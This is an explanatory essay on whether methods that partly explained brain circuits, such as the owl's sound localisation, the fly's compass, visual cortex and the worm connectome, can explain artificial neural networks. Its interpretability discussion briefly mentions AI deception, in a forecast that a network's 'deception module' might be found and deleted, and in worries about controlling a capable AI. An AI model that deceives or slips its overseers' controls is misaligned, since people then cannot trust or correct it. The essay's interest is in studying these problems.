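# Do methods that explained parts of the brain work on artificial neural networks?

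## The argument from partly explained brains

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple elements. Engineers choose a task and a layout, and a training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, often billions of them, until the outputs are good. Engineers do not write the rules the network follows, so it may perform very well even though they cannot explain how.

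Nobody designed brains or artificial neural networks to be readable, but after more than a century of work, neuroscientists can explain some parts of the brain, at least in outline. Some AI researchers find this record encouraging, and some also use neuroscientists' experimental tools, while others see the record as a warning.

### Neurons and units

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons across junctions called synapses. Some of these signals make it more likely to fire, and others make it less likely. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike along its output fibre to other cells.

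The artificial counterpart, a unit, is a single number computed from other numbers. If the incoming numbers are x₁ to xₙ, the unit takes the value

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the weights w set how much each input counts, b is a constant, and f is a simple fixed function, for instance one that turns negative sums into zero. The value a is the unit's activation for that input. It corresponds roughly to a neuron's firing rate, and the weights correspond to the strengths of synapses. Experience changes the synapses, and training changes the weights. In both systems the learning ends up in a very large number of connections.

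The resemblance does not go much further. A unit has no spikes or chemistry. Neurons connect to relatively few others, while a standard artificial layer links every unit to every unit in the layer before. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* points out that the brain's language areas seem to be full of feedback loops, whereas data in a large language model flow from input to output without looping back. Such models have "transformer" layers that perform some of the functions of feedback, such as keeping track of a word's context.

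Comparing brains with artificial networks remains worthwhile because the two can end up containing similar information despite their differences. The Transmitter describes an experiment that became the model for later ones. Neuroscientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed pictures to monkeys and recorded their brain responses. They trained networks on the same pictures, used part of the data to fit a mapping from the networks' output to the neural responses, and tested the mapping on the rest. It predicted the monkeys' responses, even though the training hadn't required the networks to work like a brain. The result is striking, but a fitted mapping can succeed even when two systems compute related information quite differently.

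### What would count as explaining a network

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a trained network's behaviour by its internal parts and their interactions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes it as bottom-up work on features, neurons, layers and connections that draws on fields including neuroscience, physics and systems biology. Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's stricter definition, an explanation belongs to the field only if it is about the model itself, refers to things present in it, traces a causal mechanism, and could turn out false.

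The vision scientist David Marr split the question "How does it work?" into three levels. The first is what problem a system solves, and why that problem. The second is what algorithm it uses, meaning how it represents its inputs and which steps it takes. The third is how physical material implements the algorithm. A shop till, for example, solves the problem of addition, because customers owe the sum of the prices. Its algorithm may be to add the digits column by column and carry. Its implementation is cogs in an old till and transistors in a new one. Understanding one level isn't enough to understand the others. An engineer with a complete wiring diagram may not realise that the till is adding, and someone who knows that it adds may not know whether it does so in decimal or binary. With an artificial network, researchers have the implementation from the start, because every weight is stored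 in a file, but they lack the algorithm and often don't know which problem a given part of the network solves. With a brain, their knowledge is incomplete at all three levels.

AI researchers and neuroscientists mean different things by "interpretability". *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience* (Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko, 2022) points out that AI researchers want to know how a network's components contribute to its output, while neuroscientists want those components to correspond to brain areas or brain phenomena. The paper concludes that each field can pursue its own aim independently. A neuroscientist's tools could therefore explain a network that is a poor model of the brain, and a good match to brain data does not by itself explain how a network reaches its answers.

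### Three inferences from one record

People draw three conclusions about networks from the history of neuroscience and often run them together.

The argument from intelligibility is that brains turned out to be partly intelligible, so artificial networks can be too. The argument from tools is more specific. It is that certain methods worked on brains, so they should work on artificial networks. The opposing argument, from slow progress, is that a century of neuroscience has explained little, so interpretability will explain little as well.

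Each of these claims can be true even if the others are false. Networks might be intelligible even if every borrowed tool fails on them, because researchers may invent better ones. A single tool might work on networks even though most of the brain, and most of any large network, remains unexplained. And neuroscience might have progressed slowly because of difficulties with living tissue that don't apply to software.

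### Pope's aliens

*The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* (Quintin Pope, 2021) presents its argument from intelligibility as a thought experiment. An alien gives researchers a collection of AI agents, some about as clever as a rat and some as clever as a human. The agents run on something like neural nets, and the alien didn't try to make them understandable. The researchers have a few decades to study them, using only 1960s technology. Signals run through the agents in both directions and in loops. Each agent is unique, and its training data are gone. Researchers can't copy, pause or re-run an agent. To see inside one, they must open its hardware and insert at most ten electrodes, which risks breaking it. Each electrode is so much larger than the circuits that it can only record or influence an average of its surroundings.

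Pope then asks for predictions about whether the researchers would find places in the hardware that correspond to the agents' internal reward signal, and whether those places would be much the same from agent to agent. Pope also asks whether running a current through them would directly increase the reward the agents perceive, and whether the position of the electrode would change the kind and strength of the behaviour that follows. Roughly this happened with brains, beginning with the reward stimulation of rats in 1953, although anyone going by the record of machine-learning interpretability would call such results very unlikely.

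Pope also cites later work in which researchers reversibly switched off conditioned fear in mice, relieved some treatment-resistant depression by stimulating selected neurons, roughly reconstructed images from brain activity, and detected lies from brain scans. Even fairly pessimistic studies of this lie detection report accuracies of about 75 per cent. These results came from brains that evolution did not select for being easy to interpret, so Pope concludes that capable and interpretable designs must exist and be fairly easy to find, and that engineers who aim at interpretability should do better than evolution did.

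Pope's conclusion is about what is possible. It does not imply that the networks of 2021, or of today, are intelligible as they stand, and Pope does not claim that it does. When a commenter took the essay to be about borrowing methods, Pope replied that the brain's legibility shows how much room there is to make networks more legible. He said he was not arguing that anyone could effectively adapt neuroscience's techniques to current systems. People who cite the essay in support of method transfer (using tools developed on brains to study networks) attribute to it a claim that Pope said he was not making.

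### The essay's own doubts, and its critics'

Pope offers four possible explanations of why brain research looks so successful, and most of them weaken the step from brains to present networks.

Larger or more robust networks may be easier to interpret. A network with too few units has to represent several concepts in one unit, so more units and more varied data might separate them.

The essay suggests reasons why brains may be more interpretable than artificial networks of the same size. One concerns dropout, a training method that switches off a random share of an artificial network's units at each step. If that share is 10 per cent, a concept stored in a single unit is lost one time in ten. A concept stored in three units is lost completely only when all three are off, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one time in a thousand. Dropout therefore encourages a network to spread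 each concept over several units, which makes concepts hard to identify by examining units one at a time. Sparse wiring has the opposite effect. If a neuron has few connections and its response depends on whether a tree is in view, the best input is a single cell that represents trees. Long or widespread computations also use more of a brain's energy, which favours compact ones. If this explanation is right, the success in explaining parts of the brain is evidence about brains, and standard networks may lack the properties that made it possible.

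The brain results may be less impressive than they look. Pope thinks this is probably part of the truth, and mentions publication bias, cherry-picking and overselling. He says he does not really believe the 90 per cent lie-detection accuracies that some laboratories claim.

Neuroscience may instead have had advantages unrelated to the brain itself, namely more total effort and a community that wanted to understand the brain and did not give up in advance.

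The essay cannot establish whether the gap comes from a difference in effort or in the systems themselves. More work would close the gap if effort is the cause, but otherwise researchers would need different networks.

One commenter accepted the reservations but rejected the optimism. The commenter argued that reward stimulation shows only that a brain contains something coarse that almost matches the human concept of reward, and that the mismatch would be disastrous for anyone who relied on it to control a very capable AI. This seems to describe the evidence correctly. Pope defines a system as interpretable if people can understand its algorithms in the abstract or can change its internal states with useful, predictable effects. Three of his brain examples, reward stimulation, switching off fear and treating depression, meet the second condition. The other two, image reconstruction and lie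 detection, only read information out of brain activity. An electrode that makes a rat press a lever lets the experimenter influence the rat's behaviour without revealing the algorithm, in Marr's sense, by which the rat values things.

Another commenter doubted the analogy between brains and artificial networks. Brains must survive blows and parasites, the commenter argued, so they need redundancy, which is why sticking an electrode in the right area works. Trained networks are more like the shortest possible program for a task, which a reader can neither follow nor safely alter. Pope replied that dropout and other random noise disturb a network in training far more often than blows to the head disturb a brain. That answers the point about robustness, but his essay had just counted dropout as very bad for interpretability. Robustness may make it easier to get results with an imprecise electrode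 while making it harder to tell what a single unit represents.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety with a focus on brain algorithms, drew a useful distinction in the thread between "ersatz" interpretability, which collects clues about what a model is doing, and "real" interpretability, which would fully explain what it does, why and how. For example, a classifier applied to all of a network's activations might provide a clue that the network is probably thinking about blueberries. Byrnes expects such clues to remain available even for superintelligent systems. He is rather pessimistic about a full explanation, because it may be impossible to translate the concepts in a string theorist's head into terms an outsider could grasp. Pope replied that the two kinds differ only in degree, since better explanations just leave out less of what determines behaviour.

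Clues also have weaknesses. *The Story So Far*, a lay overview of the field, notes that a detector built from examples of cats in certain contexts will be biased towards those contexts, and that a network may have several cat concepts where the researcher assumed one. Another commenter on Pope's essay asked whether the real difference is between explanations that hold in typical cases and those that hold in the worst case. This is the difference that matters for safety, and nearly all the brain results Pope lists are about typical cases.

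People have continued to make the argument from intelligibility since 2021. Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, gave a version of it in a July 2025 interview with Wiblin. He argued that neither evolution nor training favours systems that humans can follow, yet biology has been an extremely fruitful science. He calls the field an attempt at "the biology of AI". By then Nanda had also given up hope of complete reverse-engineering and regarded interpretability as one useful tool among many. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the underlying assumption as a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and consider a precondition for the field's success. Partly explained brains lend the conjecture some support, but how much depends on how far the explanations reach and whether they are explanations or only clues.

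### The argument from slow progress

Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist at New York University, stated the pessimists' premise at a workshop in March 2023. She told an audience of AI researchers that her field had existed for more than 100 years and, in her opinion, "is not delivering". The Transmitter notes that neuroscience still has no general theory of the brain. But Lindsay concluded that neuroscience and AI should merge, and that neuroscience would gain more from it.

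Peter S. Park is more pessimistic in *The limited upside of interpretability*. He argues that the best way to predict what a complex agent will do in an environment is to run it in exactly that environment. He appeals to computational irreducibility, which means that nobody can work out a process's outcome faster than by running it. Coarse models might still predict reliably in unfamiliar conditions, but only within a limited scope. In the surrounding discussion, someone asked why the Human Brain Project, a large European programme to simulate the brain, had failed, and whether interpreters of very large networks should expect to do better. A participant who had worked in neuroscience disputed this pessimism, saying that understanding of the brain had improved vastly in twenty years, though probably more slowly than AI safety requires, and that interpretability remained a reasonable bet.

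The Human Brain Project is a weak precedent for artificial networks. Its hard task was to build a working simulation, but an artificial network is already an exact simulation of itself. Researchers can read every activation in it and repeat any run. Irreducibility also proves less than it seems to, because a process that is unpredictable in full detail may still have parts with predictable effects. Park concedes this by allowing for coarse models.

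A remark by Byrnes gives the pessimists better support. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, he says that understanding the brain well enough to build something like it is dramatically easier than understanding it fully. He compares the easier task to knowing how to train a ConvNet, a common kind of image-recognition network. AI engineers already have that knowledge, but interpretability researchers are seeking the harder kind, where neuroscience has had little success. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) reports that the field's success stories are multiplying quickly, while outsiders still respond with anything from scepticism to dismissal. Neuroscience's slow progress over a century is a reason to expect interpretability to be slow too, but it doesn't show which parts of a network will be understood first.

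### The argument from tools, premise by premise

At the 2023 workshop the speakers talked about ablation, which means removing or silencing part of a network as a surgeon might lesion a brain, and about probing, which means reading information out of activations as an electrode reads it out of tissue. A shared vocabulary does not yet amount to an argument. Nor does a comparison with medical instruments: when Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that the field has been trying to create the analogue of a highly precise MRI scanner for AI models, he names a goal and makes no claim that the methods of brain imaging will reach it. An actual argument for transferring a tool needs three premises:

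1. The tool explained the brain system.
2. It did so because that system has certain features.
3. The network has those features.

One forecast about the future of interpretability starts from the view that brains and artificial networks are similar enough for knowledge of one to serve as a first guess about the other. Neuroscientists have been able to assign many skills, such as language use and memory consolidation, to particular brain regions because the brain is modular, meaning that different parts do different jobs. If training also produces modules in a network, researchers should be able to find them from the pattern of connections, perhaps with only crude measurements. They might then delete a module for deception by setting its weights to zero, without learning to read individual thoughts.

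Critics objected to the starting point. They granted that networks have more in common with brains than with most other algorithms, but said it does not follow that people will come to understand them in the same way, especially as nobody has access to all the parameters of a brain. One critic complained that a default which holds "except where we have reasons to think otherwise" is almost a tautology. The reply was that base rates also work this way, since one starts from the reference class and then adjusts. That is fair, but the argument then depends entirely on the adjustments, which the three premises are meant to supply.

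The first premise needs evidence that the tool explained something rather than merely returned a result. An explanation should predict responses to stimuli not used to build it, predict what happens when an experimenter intervenes, and hold up against rival accounts of the same data. This standard already somewhat weakens the forecast, because finding the region responsible for a skill often reveals little about how the skill works. In Marr's terms, the region's location is a fact about implementation, useful mainly for showing later researchers where to look.

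People most often leave out the second premise. Testing it requires finding where the tool stops working, and vision research provides an example. Neuroscientists can characterise cells in the early stages of the visual system by showing an animal lines and gratings at different angles. The same method works less well in the later stages, where, as Lindsay told The Transmitter, it becomes harder to find any simple feature that explains the responses. Since the brain and the technique are the same in both cases, the early success must be partly due to the early cells, which respond to properties an experimenter can name and vary. Such comparisons are rare. Artificial systems allow a cleaner test because their builders can add or remove a feature and see whether the tool still works.

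Researchers can check the third premise directly in the network, but the results may be mixed. Filan and colleagues called a network modular to the extent that its units divide into sets with strong connections within each set and weak ones between sets. They pruned simple trained networks, ran clustering algorithms on the remaining connections, and found more modularity than expected. It is less clear whether such clusters correspond to separate functions. Some studies have traced circuits, which are sets of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation, but the same line of work has also found units that respond to several unrelated things.

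Sometimes the premise is plainly false. Pope's oversized electrode can work only if neighbouring neurons do related jobs, so that an average over them is meaningful. A standard fully connected layer has no neighbourhoods, because shuffling its units along with their weights doesn't change the function the network computes. An experimenter can instead group units by what they respond to and stimulate each group. But that is a new method, which assumes that units with similar responses have similar effects, so the electrode's record in brains is no longer evidence that it works.

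If a method didn't actually explain part of the brain, its use in neuroscience no longer supports using it on artificial networks, though it may still work on them for other reasons. Some methods that explained little about the brain may have failed because recordings were noisy or covered too few cells. Neither limit applies to an artificial network in which every activation is recorded.

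## Which brain systems have been explained, and how firmly

Neuroscientists have explained very little of any brain with an account that predicts new responses and the effects of interventions, and that outperforms rival accounts. Two small circuits come close to meeting this standard. Barn owls use one to locate sounds, and fruit flies use the other to keep track of which way they are facing. Researchers have worked at least as hard on the visual cortex of mammals, the nervous system of a tiny worm and the nerve cells that drive a crab's stomach, but still understand each only partly.

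### The barn owl's delay lines

A barn owl can catch a mouse in total darkness by listening to the noise the mouse makes. A sound from the owl's right reaches its right ear slightly before its left. If the path to the left ear is two centimetres longer, the sound arrives there about 60 microseconds (millionths of a second) later. A neuron's spike lasts roughly a thousand microseconds, so the owl has to measure an interval much shorter than the signals it uses to measure it.

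In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed how a brain might locate a sound from the difference in its arrival time at the two ears. Nerve fibres take time to carry a spike, so a longer fibre can serve as a delay line. Jeffress combined delay lines with coincidence detectors, which are neurons that fire most when spikes from both ears reach them together. If fibres from the two ears run past a row of detectors from opposite ends, each detector responds best to one particular time difference.

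Carr and Konishi reported finding this arrangement in the owl's brainstem in 1990. Fibres from one ear's pathway enter a thin sheet of neurons, the nucleus laminaris, from above, and fibres from the other ear's pathway enter from below. They recorded at different depths and found that spikes arrived later the further they travelled, with a total delay of about 160 microseconds across 700 micrometres of tissue. Neurons in the sheet responded most strongly when spikes from the two sides arrived together.

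With those figures, an idealised version is easy to work through. Suppose that a spike from the right ear takes t microseconds to reach a certain detector after entering the sheet. A spike from the left ear, coming from the opposite surface, then takes 160 − t. If the sound reaches the left ear 60 microseconds late, the spikes meet where

t = 60 + (160 − t)

which gives t = 110. The right-ear spike has travelled for 110 microseconds, while the left-ear spike started 60 microseconds later and travelled for 50. For a sound straight ahead, t would be 80, halfway through the sheet. The time difference has moved the peak of activity by about 130 micrometres, and later stages of the brain can read the sound's direction from where the peak is. (The real owl has one such sheet on each side of the brain, each concerned mainly with sounds from the opposite side.)

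The account also predicts that owls will misjudge the direction of some sounds. Each detector handles a narrow band of pitches. In a pure tone of 5,000 cycles per second, the waves are 200 microseconds apart, so a detector set for a 60-microsecond lead by the right ear also responds when the left ear leads by 140. The two cases differ by exactly one wave. Saberi and colleagues reported in 1999 that owls turned towards phantom sources when they heard narrow-band sounds, but not when the sounds contained a wider range of pitches. That fits a later stage of processing in the midbrain, where neurons combine signals from detectors for many pitches. These neurons also use loudness differences between the ears, which vary with a sound's height because the owl's ears are asymmetrical. Together the neurons form a map in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring patches of space. Knudsen and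 Konishi found this map in 1978, before anyone knew how the owl's brain computed it.

For decades many textbooks gave Jeffress's scheme as the explanation for mammals too. McAlpine, Jiang and Palmer tested this in guinea pigs in 2001. If the scheme were right, different cells should prefer different time differences, spread over the range that the animal's head can produce. But most of the cells they recorded preferred time differences longer than a guinea pig's head can produce, and the preference depended on pitch. Within the natural range, such a cell's activity steadily rises or falls as the source moves from one side to the other. The brain could therefore work out direction by comparing the overall activity of its two sides, without a map of delays.

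Brand, Grothe and colleagues followed this up in gerbils in 2002. When they chemically blocked inhibition of the timing cells, the cells' preferred time differences moved towards zero, which suggested that precisely timed inhibition sets those preferences, as fibre length does in the owl. Recordings from inside the cells later cast doubt on that role for inhibition, so the mammalian mechanism is less settled than the owl's. Harper and McAlpine calculated in 2004 that the best arrangement of preferred time differences depends on head size and pitch, which may be why owls and small mammals differ. In Marr's terms, both solve the same problem, and both use coincidence detection, but they seem to represent the answer differently, so someone who generalised from the owl would have got much of the mammal's algorithm wrong.

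### The fly's compass

A fly needs to know its heading even when it can't see anything. In the 1990s, theorists thinking about rats proposed that a brain could store a heading in a ring of neurons. Each neuron stands for one direction. It excites neurons that stand for similar directions and, directly or through other cells, inhibits the rest. Neighbouring neurons keep one another active in a self-sustaining patch of activity, called a bump. The inhibition prevents a second bump from forming. The bump can rest anywhere on the ring, and its position represents the heading.

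An attractor is a state, or a continuous set of states, to which a network's activity returns after a small disturbance. Such a network is called a ring attractor because its states form a circle. The bump regains its shape after being distorted, but stays at its new position if something pushes it along the ring.

Seelig and Jayaraman, in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, reported such a bump in 2015. They held a fly's head still under a microscope while the fly walked on a floating ball, inside a display that turned with it. A protein in the fly's compass neurons glowed when the cells were active. These neurons fill a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the brain, each occupying one wedge. A single bump of activity, about 80 degrees wide, moved around the doughnut as the fly turned.

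Seelig and Jayaraman tested whether the bump was just an image of the stripe on the display by showing flies a scene with many features. If the ring were a visual map, this scene should have produced a broader and more complicated pattern, but they still saw one bump of nearly the same width. Two identical stripes on opposite sides also produced only one bump, though it occasionally switched from one alignment to the other. In darkness the bump followed the fly's turns, with errors that built up over time, and it sometimes held its position for more than 30 seconds while the fly stood still.

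Recordings like these can't show whether the compass neurons hold the heading or only display one held by other cells. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested this with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. They used a laser to create a second bump elsewhere on the ring, and as it grew, the original bump faded away. After they switched the laser off, the artificial bump settled to a natural size and persisted, either staying in place for several seconds or drifting slowly. The neurons therefore help to hold the heading, because if they only displayed it, the original bump would have returned.

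Kim and colleagues' results ruled out some rival explanations. A simple winner-take-all circuit also allows only one bump, but that bump should sometimes vanish and reappear far away, whereas the artificial bump drifted gradually through neighbouring positions. When the researchers lit two places at once, they could always suppress one bump by brightening the light on the other, as they would expect if the neurons inhibit one another.

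They then compared two kinds of ring attractor, one with short-range excitation and one with connections that vary smoothly around the whole ring. If connections vary smoothly, a distant spot of light should need more power than a nearby one to make the bump jump. The power required at 90 and 180 degrees did not differ significantly. This null result is weak evidence by itself, but the amount of input needed also matched the short-range model and was less than the smooth model required. In the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017), Jayaraman called this "the clearest, cleanest example that we have of a neural ring attractor". He was describing his own laboratory's work, but it is hard to think of a better example.

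Two further sets of neurons, one on each side of the fly's brain, turn the compass. They receive the heading from the compass and send it back shifted slightly to one side. When the fly turns, one set becomes more active than the other and pulls the bump around. According to *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* (2017), the compass can't properly track heading in the dark without these neurons, and stimulating them moves the bump by predictable amounts. *The Neuroanatomical Ultrastructure and Function of a Biological Ring Attractor*, an electron microscope study, confirmed that the fly's brain contains the core components of a ring attractor, and also found connections that the theory had not predicted.

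One puzzle was that the fly seemed to have too few neurons. Its compass has fewer than 50, in eight groups spaced 45 degrees apart, whereas theorists had assumed that a smooth ring attractor needs a great many. With so few, the bump ought to slide into a handful of favoured directions. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, looked for this in flies walking in darkness and did not find it. Several flies' bumps showed no favoured resting places and followed even slow turns. (Seelig and Jayaraman had seen the bump miss very slow turns, so the accuracy varies, and the ball may be partly to blame.)

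Noorman and colleagues then worked out how a small ring could manage this. In their model the connection between neurons j and k has the strength

W = J_I + J_E cos(θⱼ − θₖ)

where θⱼ and θₖ are the directions for which the two neurons stand. J_I is a constant, negative here, so it inhibits all neurons equally. J_E sets how strongly a connection depends on the difference between the two directions. A neuron whose total input falls below a threshold is silent. In a ring of six neurons, the bump can rest at any angle if J_E is exactly 12, 4 or 2.4. If J_E is 6, the bump slides to the nearest of six favoured directions, 60 degrees apart. The special values work because the same number of neurons stays active wherever the bump sits. As it moves, one neuron falls silent at the trailing edge at the very moment another becomes active at the leading edge.

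Even a ring of four neurons can be accurate, but the smaller the ring, the more precisely J_E must be set and the more easily noise moves the bump. Noorman and colleagues say it is unclear whether flies depend on such fine tuning. Their equation also uses smoothly varying connections, which the laser experiments gave evidence against, although Noorman and colleagues found the same effect with other patterns. Their work therefore proves that a small ring can be accurate, but the fly may use a different mechanism.

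There are other gaps in the explanation of the fly's compass. *From the fly connectome to exact ring attractor dynamics* (Biswas, Stanoev and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions of a model, built from the fly's actual wiring, that all reproduce the observed activity of the compass neurons. They predict different activity in the inhibitory neurons, so recordings from those neurons could decide between them. Earlier models of how the compass learns to line itself up with landmarks predicted that the circuit must detect when compass and visual cells are active together, but until very recently nobody knew how it did this. The Transmitter's *‘Completely new learning mechanism’ drives navigation in fruit flies* describes a December 2025 preprint in which researchers searched the wiring map for cells that could carry the necessary signal and found candidates that release a chemical called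 octopamine. When they silenced these cells, the compass no longer learned from what the fly saw.

The theory seems to hold beyond flies. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, modelled the locust's circuit, which is wired differently, and found that it too can work as a ring attractor, though it responds more slowly than the fly's and tolerates more noise. Mei, Lavian and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-ring shifter network computes head direction in zebrafish*, looked for shifting neurons in a fish, where they are mixed in with the other compass neurons. They first tested their method on 14 flies, where the anatomy showed which group each recording site belonged to. When the method assigned a site to one of the two shifting groups, it was right about 80 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. They then applied it to the fish and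 found both groups. They also found that neurons in both species become more active as the animal turns faster in either direction, which the classical models had not predicted.

### Visual cortex

The primary visual cortex is the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Around 1960, Hubel and Wiesel recorded from single neurons there in anaesthetised cats and found that many responded to a bar or edge only at a particular angle. Some, which they called simple cells, also needed the bar or edge to be in a particular place, while others, called complex cells, tolerated small changes of position. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a simple cell could add up inputs from cells whose small, round fields of view lie in a row, and that a complex cell could add up inputs from simple cells that prefer the same angle. This wiring was a guess, but the proposal influenced the design of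 artificial networks for image recognition.

In 2005 Olshausen and Field estimated how much of the primary visual cortex (V1) this kind of account explained. They reckoned that experimenters had characterised perhaps 40 per cent of its neurons, because electrodes tend to pick up large, active cells and miss quiet ones. For those neurons, the standard models accounted for some 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in responses to natural scenes. Multiplying the two gives about 15 per cent. This figure is very rough, and predicting responses isn't the same as understanding them. Their more important point was that researchers had chosen neurons, stimuli and theories that suited one another, for example by testing cells with bars and so learning only how they respond to bars.

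Newer work has dealt with much of the sampling problem, at least in mice. MICrONS, a large American project whose main papers appeared in April 2025, recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of one mouse as it watched videos. The researchers then sliced the same cubic millimetre of tissue and photographed it with electron microscopes, which revealed about half a billion synapses. In 1979, Francis Crick had used roughly this experiment as an example of the impossible. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* notes that an earlier study had traced a thousand synapses by hand to obtain the connections among 29 cells with known preferences for angle. The new map is still a "first draft". People must check much of the automatic tracing, and the recordings are too slow to catch individual spikes from so many cells.

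Two other papers in the project show how the data can be used. Ding and colleagues found that neurons with similar preferences connect to each other more than expected from their positions, both within and between visual areas. Researchers had previously seen this rule in small samples, and the finding extends it to a whole piece of cortex. Wang and colleagues trained an artificial network on recordings from several mice. It predicted neurons' responses to kinds of stimulus that were not in its training data, and it needed little extra data to do the same for a new mouse.

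Models like this let experimenters search through far more images than they could show an animal. Walker and colleagues had already used one in 2019 to design the image that should excite a given mouse neuron most, and then confirmed in the animal that it worked. Many of these images contained corners and checkered patterns rather than the simple bars the textbook account suggests. Researchers can now predict the visual cortex's responses much better than in 2005, and they know more about which cells connect. They have made less progress on what the area computes and why, and one of their best predictors is an artificial network that they would also have to explain.

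### The worm with a complete wiring map

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons. In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete connectome, a map of the connections between its neurons. Its nervous system has still not been fully explained, which suggests that knowing the wiring is not enough.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how much can be learned from the worm's wiring. They stimulated neurons in the worm's head with light, one at a time, and watched how the others responded. Across 113 worms they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. By their strict statistical criteria, 1,310 of these pairs (6 per cent) were functionally connected, meaning that stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other by some route. Many pairs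 with a direct connection on the wiring map showed no such effect.

They also simulated the same stimulations using the connectome, along with estimates of which connections excite and which inhibit, and standard assumptions about timing. Pairs for which the simulation predicted large responses did tend to respond more. But R², the usual measure of fit, was below zero, so overall the predictions were worse than guessing the average response for every pair. Letting a computer choose the best strengths and signs for the known connections improved the fit, but it remained poor.

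Part of the explanation is that worm neurons also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid and affect cells they don't directly connect to. In mutant worms that lack much of this signalling, the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better, though still badly. The worms in the experiment also could not move and were less active than normal ones, so a neuron that responds only in a moving worm would have looked unresponsive. The simulation's assumptions could also be wrong even where the wiring map is right.

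*Synchronization properties in C. elegans* points out that certain features of the worm's wiring predict function well, especially in the circuits for movement, though it describes the relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* has a more modest aim. It models a core set of movement neurons and compares simulated stimulation with the measured atlas. This seems more promising than trying to model the whole worm from its wiring diagram.

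The worm is a less discouraging precedent for artificial networks than it first appears. Its connectome doesn't show the strengths of connections, often doesn't show their signs, and leaves out signals that travel through fluid. An artificial network's stored weights give the strength and sign of every connection, and no signals travel outside those connections. Researchers still have to work out what the network is computing, a problem the worm's biologists have hardly been able to begin studying.

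### One rhythm, many circuits

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives muscles in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Neuroscientists have identified its cells and connections, and it continues to produce its rhythms when kept in a dish. In the faster of these, the pyloric rhythm, three groups of neurons fire in a fixed order. Researchers understand quite well how this happens. One group sets the pace, and inhibition between the groups keeps them in sequence.

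In 2004, Prinz, Bucher and Marder tested how precisely a circuit's parts must be set by simulating more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit with different synapse strengths and electrical properties of the cells. About a fifth produced something like the pyloric rhythm, and more than 400,000, roughly 2 per cent, matched detailed measurements from real animals. Some of the matching circuits had almost identical rhythms even though a given synapse was weak in one and strong in another. Averaging the settings of two working circuits may not produce a working circuit.

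Real animals vary too. Schulz, Goaillard and Marder found in 2006 that the amounts of particular ion channels in the same identified neuron differed two- to fourfold between crabs. Tang and colleagues later warmed the ganglia of different crabs. The circuits were indistinguishable at ordinary temperatures and kept their rhythm over a wide range, but with further warming the rhythm broke down in different ways in different animals.

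Chemicals in the ganglion also change the strengths of its connections, so the same anatomy can produce several different circuits. An explanation of why these cells fire in this order can still be correct for every crab, even though a list of the settings in one crab may be wrong for the next. Artificial networks probably have the same problem, since training the same design from two different random starting points gives different weights but often very similar performance.

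### Predicting activity and explaining it

A part of a system can accurately predict the system's behavior without helping to produce it. Van Bree (2023), in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, gives the example of a car's speedometer. Its pointer predicts the car's speed very accurately, but someone who studied only the pointer would learn nothing about engines. The Transmitter's *Trading places* makes a similar point with L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease. Side effects such as headache might predict how much the drug is helping a patient, but treating the headache would not make the drug stop working.

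Van Bree argues that an account of a neural mechanism must include an algorithm and evidence of which parts of the brain carry it out. Knowing the order in which regions become active is not enough. The practical test is whether researchers can intervene on those parts to produce a different, specified result. Some neuroscientists would relax this standard and count a description of how the activity of a whole population of neurons changes over time as an explanation in itself. Van Bree thinks such descriptions can help researchers find a mechanism but cannot replace one.

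The explanation of the fly's basic compass passes this test. Researchers can write a new heading into the ring, and the theory predicts what will happen to the old one. The explanation of the owl's system passes most of it, because the measured delays predict which cell should respond to which time difference. The crab's rhythm has a mechanism whose exact settings vary. The worm atlas records causal effects, not just correlations, but for most pairs of neurons it doesn't show what the signal is for. Models of mouse visual cortex predict the most responses but explain the least about the steps that produce them.

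Accurate prediction is even weaker evidence of understanding in an artificial network than in a brain, because running the network already gives its exact output. It is harder to find a shorter description that still predicts the output correctly when someone changes the input or the network.

### What made the owl and the fly tractable

In both cases researchers knew which variable to look for. The owl's circuit measures a time difference and the fly's stores an angle. Experimenters can set either variable precisely, vary it smoothly and compare it with the animal's behaviour, since an owl turns its head towards a sound and a fly's turns move the ball. Both circuits use few cell types. Both also lay the variable out in space, so researchers could see a time difference as a depth in a sheet and a heading as a position on a ring. A circuit evidently doesn't have to be physically separate to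 be understood, since the fly's compass is not isolated from the rest of the brain. According to *Grand challenges for systems neuroscience*, 93.3 per cent of fly neurons belong to strongly connected networks.

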